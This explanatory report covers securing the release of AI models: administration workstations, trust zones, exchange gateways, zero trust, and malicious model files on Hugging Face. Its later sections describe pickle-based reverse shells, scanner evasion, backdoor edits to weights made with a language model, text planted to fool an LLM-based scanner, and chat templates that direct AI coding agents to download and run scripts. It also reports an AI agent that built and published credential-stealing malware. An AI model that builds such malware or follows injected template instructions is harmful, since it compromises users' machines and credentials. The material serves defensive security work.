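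Buying such a workstation may also be difficult. ANSSI developed its own, called CLIP OS, and approved version 4 for handling restricted government information alongside ordinary data, but no longer maintains it. The new guide helps manufacturers prepare a product for a security evaluation. An organisation that assembles its own workstation from a standard laptop and free virtualisation software would have to do this preparation itself, and wouldn't meet the condition in R9- until it had.

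### Microsoft's and Britain's versions

Microsoft and the British authorities call a dedicated administration workstation a privileged access workstation, or PAW. In Microsoft's current design, an administrator signs in to a hardened PAW with a dedicated account. They must then request a privileged role for a limited time before they can open a particular management tool and make the change. The login service checks both the account and the device, so a correct password from an unknown laptop isn't enough.

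ANSSI relies more on keeping the administration system separate, whereas Microsoft starts with accounts. Microsoft's first phase creates dedicated administrator accounts and emergency accounts, the second introduces PAWs, the third enforces the access rules, and the fourth monitors what administrators do. Microsoft also suggests measuring the percentage of privileged actions that come from administration workstations. An AI team could use this figure to find out, for example, that a third of its model releases still come from ordinary laptops even though the company has bought PAWs.

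The two designs differ most on internet access. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations*, a training page, tells organisations to block PAWs from the internet. But Microsoft's current architecture uses the company's cloud services to check logins, manage the devices and detect attacks, so the workstation has to reach at least those. R10 forbids any internet access. A company that releases models only to its own servers can follow R10 without much trouble. One that rents its GPUs from a cloud provider manages them through the provider's web console, so it has to reach the console through an intermediary such as a jump host, or settle for letting the workstation connect to a short list of permitted addresses.

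An organisation that moves to the cloud still needs a secure workstation. According to *Protecting how you administer cloud services*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, customers always keep some responsibility for how they log in to and manage a cloud service.

For organisations that can't afford physical PAWs, Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests hosting them as virtual desktops in a tightly controlled part of its cloud. The administrator still needs another computer to open the virtual desktop. Using an everyday office laptop for this is the arrangement that ANSSI prohibits, and Microsoft's own point about impersonation applies to it. Hosting protects the administration tools from malware that only infects the laptop's files or steals its saved passwords, but it gives little protection against an attacker who watches the screen and waits for the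 administrator to log in.

The NCSC agrees with ANSSI on this. Its paper on designs to avoid, *Security Architecture Anti-patterns*, begins with "browse-up" administration, in which someone manages a system from a device that deserves less trust than the system. The paper recommends "browsing down" instead, which means using the most trusted device for administration and reaching email and the web from it through a virtual machine or a remote desktop. ANSSI's R9-- is the remote-desktop form of browsing down, but ANSSI ranks it last of three options, mainly because an attacker could come back through the connection.

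In March 2025 the NCSC introduced principles for PAWs. ETSI wrote its PAW specification first for telecoms companies but intends it for any industry. ETSI says that some risks can only be reduced with a highly trusted device, in reply to some companies that argue against PAWs because they have adopted Zero Trust, an approach that checks every request regardless of the network it comes from. Zero Trust checks rely partly on what the device reports, and malware that controls the device can falsify the report.

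ETSI also states that PAWs don't by themselves stop an insider, because their design assumes that an authenticated user is trustworthy. They can, however, make an insider easier to notice. A PAW has so few legitimate uses that a security team can investigate any unusual activity on it, which would be impractical on a data scientist's laptop that runs new code every hour.

### Cost, notebooks and workarounds

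The usual objection to dedicated workstations is that they cost too much and get in the way of work. MSEndpointMgr, a blog by IT practitioners, lists the price of the equipment, the continuing work of patching and support, and the expertise needed to design a locked-down machine that administrators can still work on. It also mentions administrators' resistance and the time they lose switching between computers. A second laptop costs far less than a data-centre GPU, and the equipment probably costs less than the staff time needed to approve software, run the update relays and help engineers whose tools have stopped working.

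AI teams have a particular reason to complain about administration workstations. Machine-learning engineers often write code in notebooks, documents that let them run it piece by piece and see the results. They install packages as they need them, search the web for error messages and ask AI assistants hosted by other companies to write code. R10 and R13 together rule out nearly all of this on an administration workstation.

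ETSI accepts that a workstation that doesn't meet its users' needs will probably lead to workarounds and unofficial systems, which increase the risk. An engineer under pressure to fix a faulty release might copy a production access token to an ordinary laptop, or connect the workstation to a phone's internet connection. The organisation may then be worse off than before it introduced the workstation, because its security team believes that every release comes from a clean machine and no longer checks other machines.

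Separating development from release answers much of the objection. Under R9, an engineer can still keep a second computer with notebooks, packages and a browser. Microsoft's less restrictive "enterprise" profile for general developers lets them run any application and visit any website as long as the device has anti-malware and threat-detection software. To release a model, the engineer needs only a browser and a command line to read the test results, compare hashes and start the release tool. The engineer can write a deployment script with an AI assistant on the development machine, have a colleague review it and then transfer it through the exchange gateway.

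This answer works less well when something breaks in production. Viewing a configuration can count as administration, so an engineer investigating a fault may need the restricted workstation just to look at one. Some faults are also hard to reproduce elsewhere, such as the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Anthropic's output, which came from one type of server. In such cases, an engineer would like to attach a notebook to the affected server, but the notebook would then run unapproved code with access to production. It is safer to copy the logs and a few failing requests to the development environment and reproduce the fault there. That takes longer and may require spare GPUs of the same type, which Campus Cyber's contributors had trouble obtaining. The team also has to remove any personal data from the requests before copying them.

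Organisations can also reduce the cost by requiring the workstation for fewer tasks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts privileged work into four tiers by the damage a compromise could do, and requires PAWs only for the top two, which cover control of the whole organisation and of its critical data, applications and cloud services. Replacing the model or system prompt of a service that thousands of customers use would fit the second tier, while restarting an internal demonstration probably would not. However, an attacker could start with a less protected task and move up from there. ETSI therefore advises organisations to examine what a compromised system connects to, and says that operators of critical infrastructure should use PAWs more widely.

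Exceptions for individual users are harder to justify. Defra, the British environment ministry, has devices whose privileged access is meant to loosen the rule allowing only trusted software, and it asks their users to understand the controls they are relaxing. This is reasonable on a development machine, where engineers have to try new software. On an administration workstation, the same exception would undo R13, and one careless package installation could give an attacker access to the release tool.

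To prevent workarounds, ETSI recommends involving users from the start. Designers should study how people actually work, not only how the official process describes it. They should not rely only on what users say they want, since users tend to ask for a faster version of what they already have. They should be equally wary of a technically perfect control that nobody uses. For an AI team, designers could watch an ordinary release and an urgent rollback to an older model before settling the list of approved tools. If the list leaves out the program that shows GPU errors, engineers will find another way to see them.

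Staff are most tempted to use the nearest laptop in an emergency. If a faulty model starts giving dangerous answers at night, the engineer on call must be able to withdraw it. ETSI wants organisations to keep PAWs available for such cases and to prepare "break-glass" accounts, which are emergency accounts that bypass the normal technical restrictions. Staff should use these accounts from a PAW, but the organisation may allow another device if no PAW is available and the need is critical. Each use must trigger an immediate alert, followed by an investigation that includes a password change. Organisations must also test the accounts regularly to make sure they still work.

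A start-up can begin with a single PAW, since ETSI allows for small deployments in which the first PAW is also the only one. A team of ten might buy a new laptop, lock it down and use it only for releases. The team would then have to withdraw the production credentials from every other machine and configure the release tool to reject them if they are used from those machines. If the old tokens still work from the engineers' everyday laptops, an attacker can use them without compromising the PAW.

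## The administration network and the transfer of a model through it

If a locked-down workstation sends commands to the production servers over the office network, an infected laptop on that network can try to attack the workstation, or attack the servers' login ports directly. The guide to secure administration therefore covers the whole path from the engineer's keyboard to the server. ANSSI wants to keep attackers out of the administration system, and to limit the damage to other systems if one gets in.

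### Trust zones

Under R5 of the administration guide, an organisation divides the systems it administers into trust zones before it designs anything else, and reviews the division before any significant change. A trust zone contains only resources with the same security needs and exposure, and administrators of the same level of trust run it. The boundaries can depend on how critical the resources are, which country they are in, who administers them, who can reach them from outside or which laws apply to the data.

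For a company that trains a language model and sells access to it, the obvious zones are the training cluster, the CI/CD servers and the production servers. The criteria may require splitting these further. If a contractor maintains half the GPU servers and employees maintain the rest, the two halves belong in different zones even if the hardware is identical, because the company may trust the contractor less than its own staff.

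By default, each trust zone has its own administration zone. Firewalls, encryption and logins separate the zones, so administrators can enter only those their work requires. An attacker who steals the training cluster administrator's account can ruin a training run or plant a backdoor in a model before its release, but cannot use the account to log in to the production servers and replace the model there.

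Small teams benefit less, because the same three engineers may run every zone and then need separate credentials in each.

### A network for administration only

R15 calls for a separate physical network for the administration system. Where that is impractical, R15- allows an IPsec tunnel over a shared network. IPsec encrypts the traffic and lets the machines at both ends verify who sent it, so other machines on the network can neither read the commands nor insert their own. ANSSI's *Zero Trust model* (2021), a short position paper, adds that the workstation must be unable to send traffic outside the tunnel. Otherwise, malware could send stolen passwords over the ordinary network while the tunnel carried the engineer's commands.

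A tunnel costs less than separate cables, but it runs over a network that other traffic can fill. If attackers flood a chatbot with requests, engineers who connect through separate cables can still reach the servers to respond.

R16 to R20 govern what may travel over the administration network. Firewalls filter traffic at the network's edge and between its zones, and each production server has its own filter. Servers also receive administrators' commands on a different network port from users' requests, so a customer who probes the chatbot's web interface doesn't find the administrators' login prompt there.

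Connections normally start on the administration side. An ANSSI sheet on secure architecture advises that traffic flow, wherever possible, from a zone of higher trust to one of lower trust. A workstation can open a session on a GPU server and receive its replies, but the server can't open a session on the workstation. To attack the workstation, an intruder on the server would have to wait for an administrator to connect, then send a reply that exploits a flaw in the administrator's software. This is harder than a direct attack, but still possible.

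R20 blocks connections between administered machines across the administration network. Every production server has a port on this network, so it links machines that the company may have separated everywhere else. Without R20, an intruder on one GPU server could use the network to attack all the others.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that engineers can use to restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely. Anyone who controls the management controller also controls the server, so the controller's network port belongs on the administration network too.

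### Tool servers, accounts and logs

Administrators do much of their work through shared tools, such as a release server. Under R22 of the administration guide (a different rule from R22 of the AI guide), these tools run on dedicated servers in each administration zone. A single release server for training and production would hold credentials for both, and an attacker who took it over could move between them without getting past a firewall.

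R27 to R30 deal with accounts. An administrator uses one account for email and documents, and a separate, unshared account only for administration. A directory is the database that stores accounts and their rights. The one that holds the administration accounts needs protection, because anyone who controls it can reset a password or add an administrator. If the office directory also held these accounts, an attacker who took it over could gain administrator access without stealing a password. In R13 of its AI guide, ANSSI likewise recommends that an AI system hosted on the internet should not use any of the organisation's internal directories to log people in.

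R36 favours two-factor authentication for administration. ANSSI's *Modèle Zero Trust* (2025) describes a strong form, in which a physical token holds the user's private key and a PIN or biometric check protects access to it. A CI/CD job can't enter a PIN, so automated processes have to prove their identity with cryptographic keys. Their accounts need especially narrow rights because the processes run unattended.

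R46 and R47 require central log collection and an administration zone reserved for logging. An intruder with administrator rights on a GPU server can erase the logs stored there, but not the copies the server has already sent to the collector. Production servers often send their logs themselves, which can require an exception to the usual direction of traffic. The collector must then accept connections from machines that may be compromised. Placing the collector in its own zone prevents a flaw in it from immediately exposing the release server.

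### Why a bastion must not bridge the two networks

Many organisations make administrators pass through a jump host, an intermediate machine on the way to the target. A bastion is a jump host that adds logging and password management. It can record a whole session, which makes misconduct easier to investigate. It can also log in to a server with a password the administrator never sees, so the password is harder to steal.

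ANSSI advises against connecting a bastion to both the office network and the administration network so that engineers can reach it from their everyday laptops. This would save the cost of dedicated workstations and appear to keep access under control, but malware on a laptop could use the engineer's open session, as in the forbidden reverse connection, and the bastion would record the attacker's commands under the engineer's name.

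The bastion is also more exposed in this position. It holds passwords or keys for many servers, and any computer on the office network can try to attack it. A single flaw in its login page could give an attacker access to all of production. A bastion inside the administration system is exposed mainly to the administration workstations, so an attacker has to compromise one of those first. The organisation therefore needs the dedicated workstation as well as the bastion. It should also avoid giving one bastion the credentials for every trust zone, because a single break-in would then give access to all of them.

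### Moving a 140 GB model into production

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 GB. Suppose a company has trained such a model and wants to run it on eight GPU servers. The files start in the training zone, where data scientists run new code every day, and must reach the production zone without a direct connection between the two zones.

The model's files pass through the exchange gateway, to which R52 to R58 apply. The gateway accepts only file-transfer protocols, so nobody can use it to open a command line on another machine. Nobody logs in to it with an administration account, because a compromised gateway could collect the password. The gateway scans incoming files, and the organisation deletes them from the gateway promptly after the transfer.

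Since 140 GB is 1,120 gigabits, one copy takes 18 minutes 40 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, or 1 minute 52 seconds at 10 Gbit/s, if nothing else uses the connection. Real transfers are somewhat slower. The table shows one possible arrangement, assuming that scanning and hashing each process 500 MB per second and that the eight GPU servers share the registry's single network connection.

| Step | Machine that acts | Account | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
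| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Copy the files to the gateway | Export server in the training zone | Transfer account that can only add files | 18 min 40 s | 1 min 52 s |
| 2. Scan the files | Exchange gateway | The gateway's own service account | 4 min 40 s | 4 min 40 s |
| 3. Fetch the files, then delete the gateway's copy | Release server in the administration system | Transfer account with no administration rights | 18 min 40 s | 1 min 52 s |
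| 4. Hash the files and compare the result with the expected hash | Release server | The release server's service account | 4 min 40 s | 4 min 40 s |
| 5. Start the approved release | Administration workstation | The engineer's own administration account, with two factors | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| 6. Copy the files to the registry | Release server | Deployment account that can add versions but not overwrite them | 18 min 40 s | 1 min 52 s |
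| 7. Fetch the model | Eight GPU servers | Read-only registry account | 2 h 29 min 20 s | 14 min 56 s |
| 8. Hash the files before loading them | Each GPU server, in parallel | Local service account | 4 min 40 s | 4 min 40 s |

Excluding human review of the release, the whole process takes about 3 hours 39 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and 35 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. Copying the files directly from the training zone to the registry would eliminate steps 2 to 5 and one of the copies, saving about 47 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. The extra time matters little for a model that changes once a month. A team that produces several test versions a day would find it more inconvenient, but it can keep those versions in the training zone until one is ready for release.

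On the slower network, the last copy takes most of the time, and the company would need that copy even without a gateway. A faster connection to the registry therefore helps more than removing a security check. At 10 Gbit/s, scanning and hashing take about 40% of the total time. Large models usually consist of many files, so a server could process four at once and finish each pass in 70 seconds, if its disks and processor are fast enough. A company that uses an IPsec tunnel should check the speed of its encryption equipment, because a device limited to 1 Gbit/s will cancel the benefit of a faster network.

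The rule on the direction of connections determines where each machine is placed. The export server and the release server connect to the gateway, which never starts a connection to either. The registry is in the production zone, so the GPU servers can fetch a model from it without connecting to the administration system.

A content scan mainly finds known malware and can't detect a backdoor in the weights. Some scanners also skip files above a certain size, so the company has to confirm that its scanner reads files of several gigabytes, even if the equipment is certified. ANSSI recommends products that it has qualified, but tells buyers to check what the qualification covers. A firewall's qualification might cover only network traffic filtering and not file inspection. The company can also check the file format and signature at this point.

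The comparison in step 4 is reliable only if the training team signs the files or sends the expected hash by a route that avoids the gateway.

Promptly deleting the model from the gateway protects its confidentiality, because an attacker could steal any copy left there. ANSSI lists the theft of weights among the possible effects of an attack and notes that knowing the weights can help an attacker carry out other attacks.

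However, the company should keep the previous approved version on the GPU servers, so that an engineer who has to withdraw a faulty model at night can switch back without waiting for another 140 GB transfer.

### When the GPUs are in a public cloud

The training, deployment and production phases can run in different places. ANSSI gives the example of an organisation that trains its model in a public cloud, then deploys and runs it on its own premises. When production is in the cloud, administrators need the provider's web console, which the administration workstation must not reach directly.

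Section 13.6 of the 2021 administration guide deals with this by using disposable jump hosts. The engineer connects from the workstation to a jump host and opens the console in a browser there. The jump host can reach only allow-listed internet addresses, such as the provider's console and login page. As with CI/CD runners, the organisation can destroy the jump host after use and create a new one from a clean image. Destroying it does not undo anything malware did while the session was open, so the engineer's cloud account still needs narrow rights.

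An allow-list can also be less restrictive than it looks, because cloud providers often keep different customers' files under the same web domains. A rule that lets the jump host reach the company's cloud storage may therefore also let malware upload stolen files to storage that the attacker has rented from the same provider. To prevent this, the company has to limit the jump host to the company's own cloud accounts, if the provider supports this.

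The company should also configure its cloud accounts to accept administrative access only from the jump hosts. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen session can bypass the jump hosts and connect to the console from any internet address.

If training and production run at the same provider, the 140 GB do not have to pass through the company's premises. The company can keep the two phases in separate cloud accounts and use a storage area in a third account as the exchange gateway. The engineer's commands go through the jump host, while the model travels over the provider's network. If the company trains the model on its own machines, it has to upload the files, which takes at least 19 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s internet connection.

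A jump host does not protect against the provider itself or against a flaw in how the provider isolates its customers from each other. In R14 of the AI guide, ANSSI recommends a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification when the data is sensitive, the system is critical to the business or the users aren't trusted. A chatbot open to the public would nearly always meet the last condition.

### Patching through relay servers

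A network without internet access still needs security updates. Under R42 to R44, organisations keep the administration system patched, obtain the updates through relay servers and test them before installing them everywhere. The relay servers download updates from approved suppliers, and the machines inside the administration system fetch them from these servers.

Testing has become harder to keep up with. Software makers fixed far more flaws in 2026 than in earlier years, partly because AI tools were finding them faster. If a thousand fixes arrive in a month and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, testing takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. Suppliers usually bundle many fixes into one update, which reduces the number of tests but makes a fault harder to trace when the bundle is large.

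Isolation helps administrators decide what to patch first. The chatbot's public interface, the relay servers and the cloud jump hosts connect to the internet, so urgent fixes for them need to be applied within hours or days. The exchange gateway also deserves priority because it handles files from the less trusted training zone. Patches for a release server that accepts connections only from administration workstations can usually wait for normal testing, but they shouldn't wait for months, because an intruder who gets past the outer defences will look for old flaws behind them.

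GPU servers need more careful testing than most machines because an update to a driver or the serving software can change the model's answers. Such faults can be hard to notice, as Anthropic found in 2025. Engineers can update one server first, give it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those from a server still running the old version.

Relay servers can also distribute a malicious update to every machine that trusts them. Waiting a few days before installing new versions gives other users time to discover the problem, but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates to AI libraries, but to install a fix right after a short test when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

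### How a dedicated network differs from zero trust

Some companies that check every request under zero trust now question whether they need a separate network. *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice from NKCS, Germany's national coordination centre for cybersecurity, describes zero trust as an approach that assumes a breach and gives every entity minimal rights.

In the form ANSSI describes, a user requesting a resource first proves their identity. A decision engine then evaluates the request based on the user's role, the sensitivity of the resource and circumstances such as the time, the place and the condition of the device. If the engine grants access, it also sets conditions for the session and keeps re-evaluating them. In one example, an employee opens a file-sharing application and repeatedly tries to read files without permission. The engine lowers the employee's trust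 level and closes the session.

The same method could protect model releases. The engine could refuse a release from a workstation that lacks recent updates. It could also end a session if an administrator who normally only deploys models starts copying model weights. An ordinary firewall would probably allow both the release and the copying, because the traffic comes from an approved machine and uses an approved connection.

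ANSSI considers an administration network and zero trust complementary. An administration network that follows ANSSI's rules already requires strong authentication and limits each administrator's rights, and a zero-trust organisation still has to segment its network to protect against network-level attacks.

A dedicated administration network and zero trust differ in what happens when an access check is wrong. Suppose an attacker has stolen an engineer's credentials and controls an office laptop. With a dedicated network, the laptop has no route to the release tool, so the credentials are of little use there. With zero trust alone, the attacker can send a request, and the policy engine has to detect that something is wrong. It may not, because its information can be out of date. If an attacker compromises an account after the engine last checked its status, the engine may keep allowing access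 until it checks again.

The dedicated network offers less protection against an attacker who already controls an administration workstation, since that machine has a legitimate route to the tool. Zero trust gives the organisation another chance to notice unusual behaviour, but ANSSI warns that behavioural analysis takes a long time to tune and that an inaccurate trust score can give a false sense of security.

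Zero trust also concentrates control over access in the decision engine. An attacker who controls the engine can grant access to anyone, and a fault in it can lock out legitimate users. ANSSI therefore applies the workstation rules of its administration guide to the engine's administrators too. An organisation that adopts zero trust still needs a secure administration system, if only to protect the engine.

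In its 2021 position paper, ANSSI called it imperative to exclude administration workstations from the zero-trust model. The 2025 text doesn't repeat that wording, but it keeps most of the restrictions. A device's trust score may never exceed the level assigned to its type, so an administrator may not use a personal laptop for administration even if it passes every check. Privileged access should go through an IPsec tunnel, and administrators should use a different access route from ordinary users.

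The joint paper by ANSSI and Germany's BSI on systems built on large language models concerns what a model can do once it is running, whereas the administration network controls who can install or change it. As ANSSI explains, the paper recommends limited access rights, human supervision and transparency in the systems' decisions. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the paper's release in August 2025 but mistakenly named the data-protection authority CNIL as the French co-author.

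A company needs both kinds of protection. If a chatbot reads a document containing a hidden malicious instruction, the administration network won't stop the chatbot from following it, but narrow access rights will limit the harm. If an attacker uses an administrator's account to replace the chatbot's weights, the new model inherits the old one's access rights. Checks on each request may then detect nothing until the model tries to exceed those rights, and it can give customers bad advice without doing so.

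ANSSI suggests that organisations that can't do everything at once may reduce risk more by improving their administration system than by adopting zero-trust technology. This is reasonable advice for a company with its own data centre, but less useful to a start-up that rents all its servers, has hardly any network of its own to separate and already relies on its cloud provider to check accounts and devices.

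## Malicious model files and safer formats

The administration system delivers any model file an engineer approves. Many organisations adapt a model from a public hub instead of training their own, so the file often comes from someone they don't know. Some model files can take over a computer as soon as a program opens them.

### How opening a file can run code

A program that is using a model holds it in memory as linked objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. To save the model, the program turns these objects into a string of bytes, and another program later rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in module called pickle for this.

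A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which Python carries out in order. Most are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some import a function from a library on the computer, some call that function, and others change objects that already exist in the program. Pickle needs these abilities because models can contain unusual objects that only a particular library's code can build.

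A pickle file can call functions that run operating system commands. An attacker can write a file that starts a malicious program and then rebuilds a working model, so the victim notices nothing. The malicious program has the same permissions as the software that opened the file. On a GPU server, it might be able to read the registry's access token or the other models on the disk.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this danger has been publicised since 2011. Pickle spread anyway because it is convenient and because PyTorch, the leading framework for building neural networks, uses it to save models.

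### The nullifAI files

The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. Both models contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and waits for commands. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. The entry *nullifAI* in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's incident catalogue dates the discovery to February, probably because the findings became public then.

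Hugging Face used Picklescan, which searches pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. PyTorch normally packs its files in ZIP archives, but these two were in 7z archives, which is probably why Picklescan didn't flag them. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them either, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. The models didn't imitate a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept than a real campaign.

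The files also exposed a more serious weakness in Picklescan. In both files, the list of instructions was broken shortly after the reverse shell code. Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, so a damaged file produced an error message but no warning. Python doesn't check the whole file before running it, so it runs the attacker's code before it reaches the damage.

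ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact version. After the researchers inserted one byte near the end, Picklescan reported only an error, but Python still wrote the text before failing.

Hugging Face removed the two models in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to find threats in broken files. But Picklescan still depended on its list of dangerous functions, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx had already found functions that could run code and weren't on it. Hugging Face chose to keep scanning pickle files rather than ban them.

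### Attacks since then

In March 2026, someone uploaded another reverse shell to Hugging Face, disguised as a version of the Qwen2 language model. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners detected it in that time, according to Ali and Case (2026) in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. The attacker had packed it in an old archive format that PyTorch still opens. The weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 kB, so a simple size check would have exposed it.

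Attackers can also infect users without pickle. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository's instructions had users run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that HiddenLayer, the company that discovered the attack, considered this figure almost certainly inflated. The number of victims is therefore unknown, but a team that chooses models by popularity could easily have picked this one.

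On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with the "trust remote code" option would have run a program that stole their credentials before the software read any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts that the agent tried the program on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of victims.

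### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found that 44.9% contained pickle models. Qin and colleagues later examined 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929 (9.3%).

The first study included old repositories and the second only new ones, so the two figures don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. Developers of new models have largely moved to other formats, while older pickle files remain on the hub. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). However, most of those downloads came from repositories that also offered a safer version, and the count doesn't show which file people used.

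Adoption looks much lower across the whole hub. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that 6.6% of all models use safetensors, the main safer format for weights. A company will rarely need pickle for a well-known language model, but a specialised model may be available only in that format.

PyTorch can also open pickle files in a restricted mode, now the default, which allows only a short list of approved functions. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, this mode blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries turn it off to load their own models, so an engineer may wrongly believe that it is protecting the server.

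### How often scanners miss malicious files

Ali and Case tested four scanners on the same 336 models; the table shows the results. They also used their own tool, ModelShield, to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs.

| Scanner | Missed, of 84 known malicious models | False alarms, of 252 harmless models | Missed, of 41 malicious models found in 2026 |
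| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) | 29 (71%) |
| PickleScan | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) | 18 (44%) |
| Fickling | 82 (98%) | 252 (100%) | 8 (20%) |
| ModelAudit | 2 (2%) | 91 (36%) | 3 (7%) |

The results for recent files probably better reflect what a pipeline will face, although 41 is a small sample. A scanner's results also depend heavily on how the attacker packed the file. Fickling missed nearly all the older malicious models, mainly because it couldn't open PyTorch archives, but it caught all 19 plain pickle files in the newer group.

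ModelShield loads and runs each model, then monitors what the model does to the computer. Its perfect score on the 41 models means little, since ModelShield was the tool that found them. A check on 10,000 models is more informative. The four scanners together flagged 565 of these, and a manual review confirmed eight as malicious. A security team relying on the scanners would have had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models.

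Published miss rates can also leave out files that a scanner fails to read. Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan missed none of the malicious models it could scan in their collection of 1,051. But this miss rate excludes seven malicious examples with unusual packaging, which none of the three scanners they tested could read.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, shows the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers built 135 groups of test files and labelled each group malicious or harmless. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 groups (49.6%), and every verdict was correct. It didn't finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious groups, so a pipeline that accepts any file that doesn't trigger a warning would have let all 48 in. Because the researchers made the files themselves, the percentages don't predict results on a public hub, but they show why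 an incomplete scan can't count as a pass.

Language models may reduce false alarms. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do without running its dangerous instructions. A language model then judges whether that behaviour is normal. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in the team's collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a smaller language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious models. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. This didn't work in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might.

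### Safetensors and ANSSI's R6

ANSSI prefers formats that strictly separate a model's parameters from executable code. In R6 of its AI guide, it recommends secure formats such as safetensors and says that organisations should forbid insecure ones such as pickle.

Docs.rs' *safetensors* describes the three parts of a safetensors file. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer.

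| Part | Length | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header length | 8 bytes | A whole number, N |
| Header | N bytes | Text in JSON, a simple format for names and values, giving each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions |
| Data | The rest of the file | The numbers themselves |

Suppose the first tensor has the shape 1 × 16 × 256 and stores each number in two bytes. It contains 4,096 numbers, so it takes up 8,192 bytes, and the header lists its start and end positions as 0 and 8,192. If the header is 200 bytes long, the program skips the first 208 bytes of the file and copies the next 8,192 into memory. It then does the same for the other tensors.

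The loading software never has to call a function named in the file. If an attacker replaces a tensor's name with an operating system command, the software treats the command as a name. If the attacker puts a hostile program among the weights, the software treats its bytes as numbers, and the model will probably produce nonsense.

The simple layout has other advantages. The loader rejects headers above 100 MB, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, so a malformed header can't use up the computer's memory. Software can also read the header of a file on the hub without downloading the rest, according to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, so an organisation can check the names, shapes and total size of the tensors before it downloads a 140 GB model.

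A company that deploys well-known language models can follow R6 with little effort, because the developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all published them in safetensors. But people who adapt these models sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings, so the company still has to check every file in the repository. R6 is harder to follow for other kinds of model. In the PickleBall tests, PyTorch's restricted mode couldn't load any of the 51 models from one popular image-recognition library, because rebuilding them requires functions outside the mode's approved list.

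Safetensors also leaves out the program code that defines the network. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a format containing only weights shifts trust to the code and settings distributed separately. The fake Llama model of November 2026 exploited this trust by carrying its attack in the configuration and the accompanying Python files.

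### What a safe format does not reveal

In the example above, changing one weight swaps one number for another, which replaces two of the tensor's 8,192 bytes and leaves the header correct. The experiment in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* used a general-purpose language model to make edits of this kind. A safetensors file altered in this way would load normally and contain no code for a scanner to find.

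Attackers have also begun to use chat templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), about 226,000 of them held files in GGUF, the format that keeps the template and the weights together. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them.

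For two of the models, the attacker had added a Windows program to the end of the file, after the last tensor, in a part that the software running the model never reads. The program could steal passwords and record keystrokes. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that nothing started the program until 26 November, when the attacker changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to extract and run it. The other three models had templates that directed AI coding agents to download and run a script.

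The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading because it counts downloads rather than infections. Chatting with either of the first two models did no harm unless the user ran the suggested command, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). People who downloaded the models before 26 November had the hidden program but not the template that used it. Still, a company that approved one of these models on 25 November and let its servers fetch the latest version two days later would have deployed a different file from the one it had checked.

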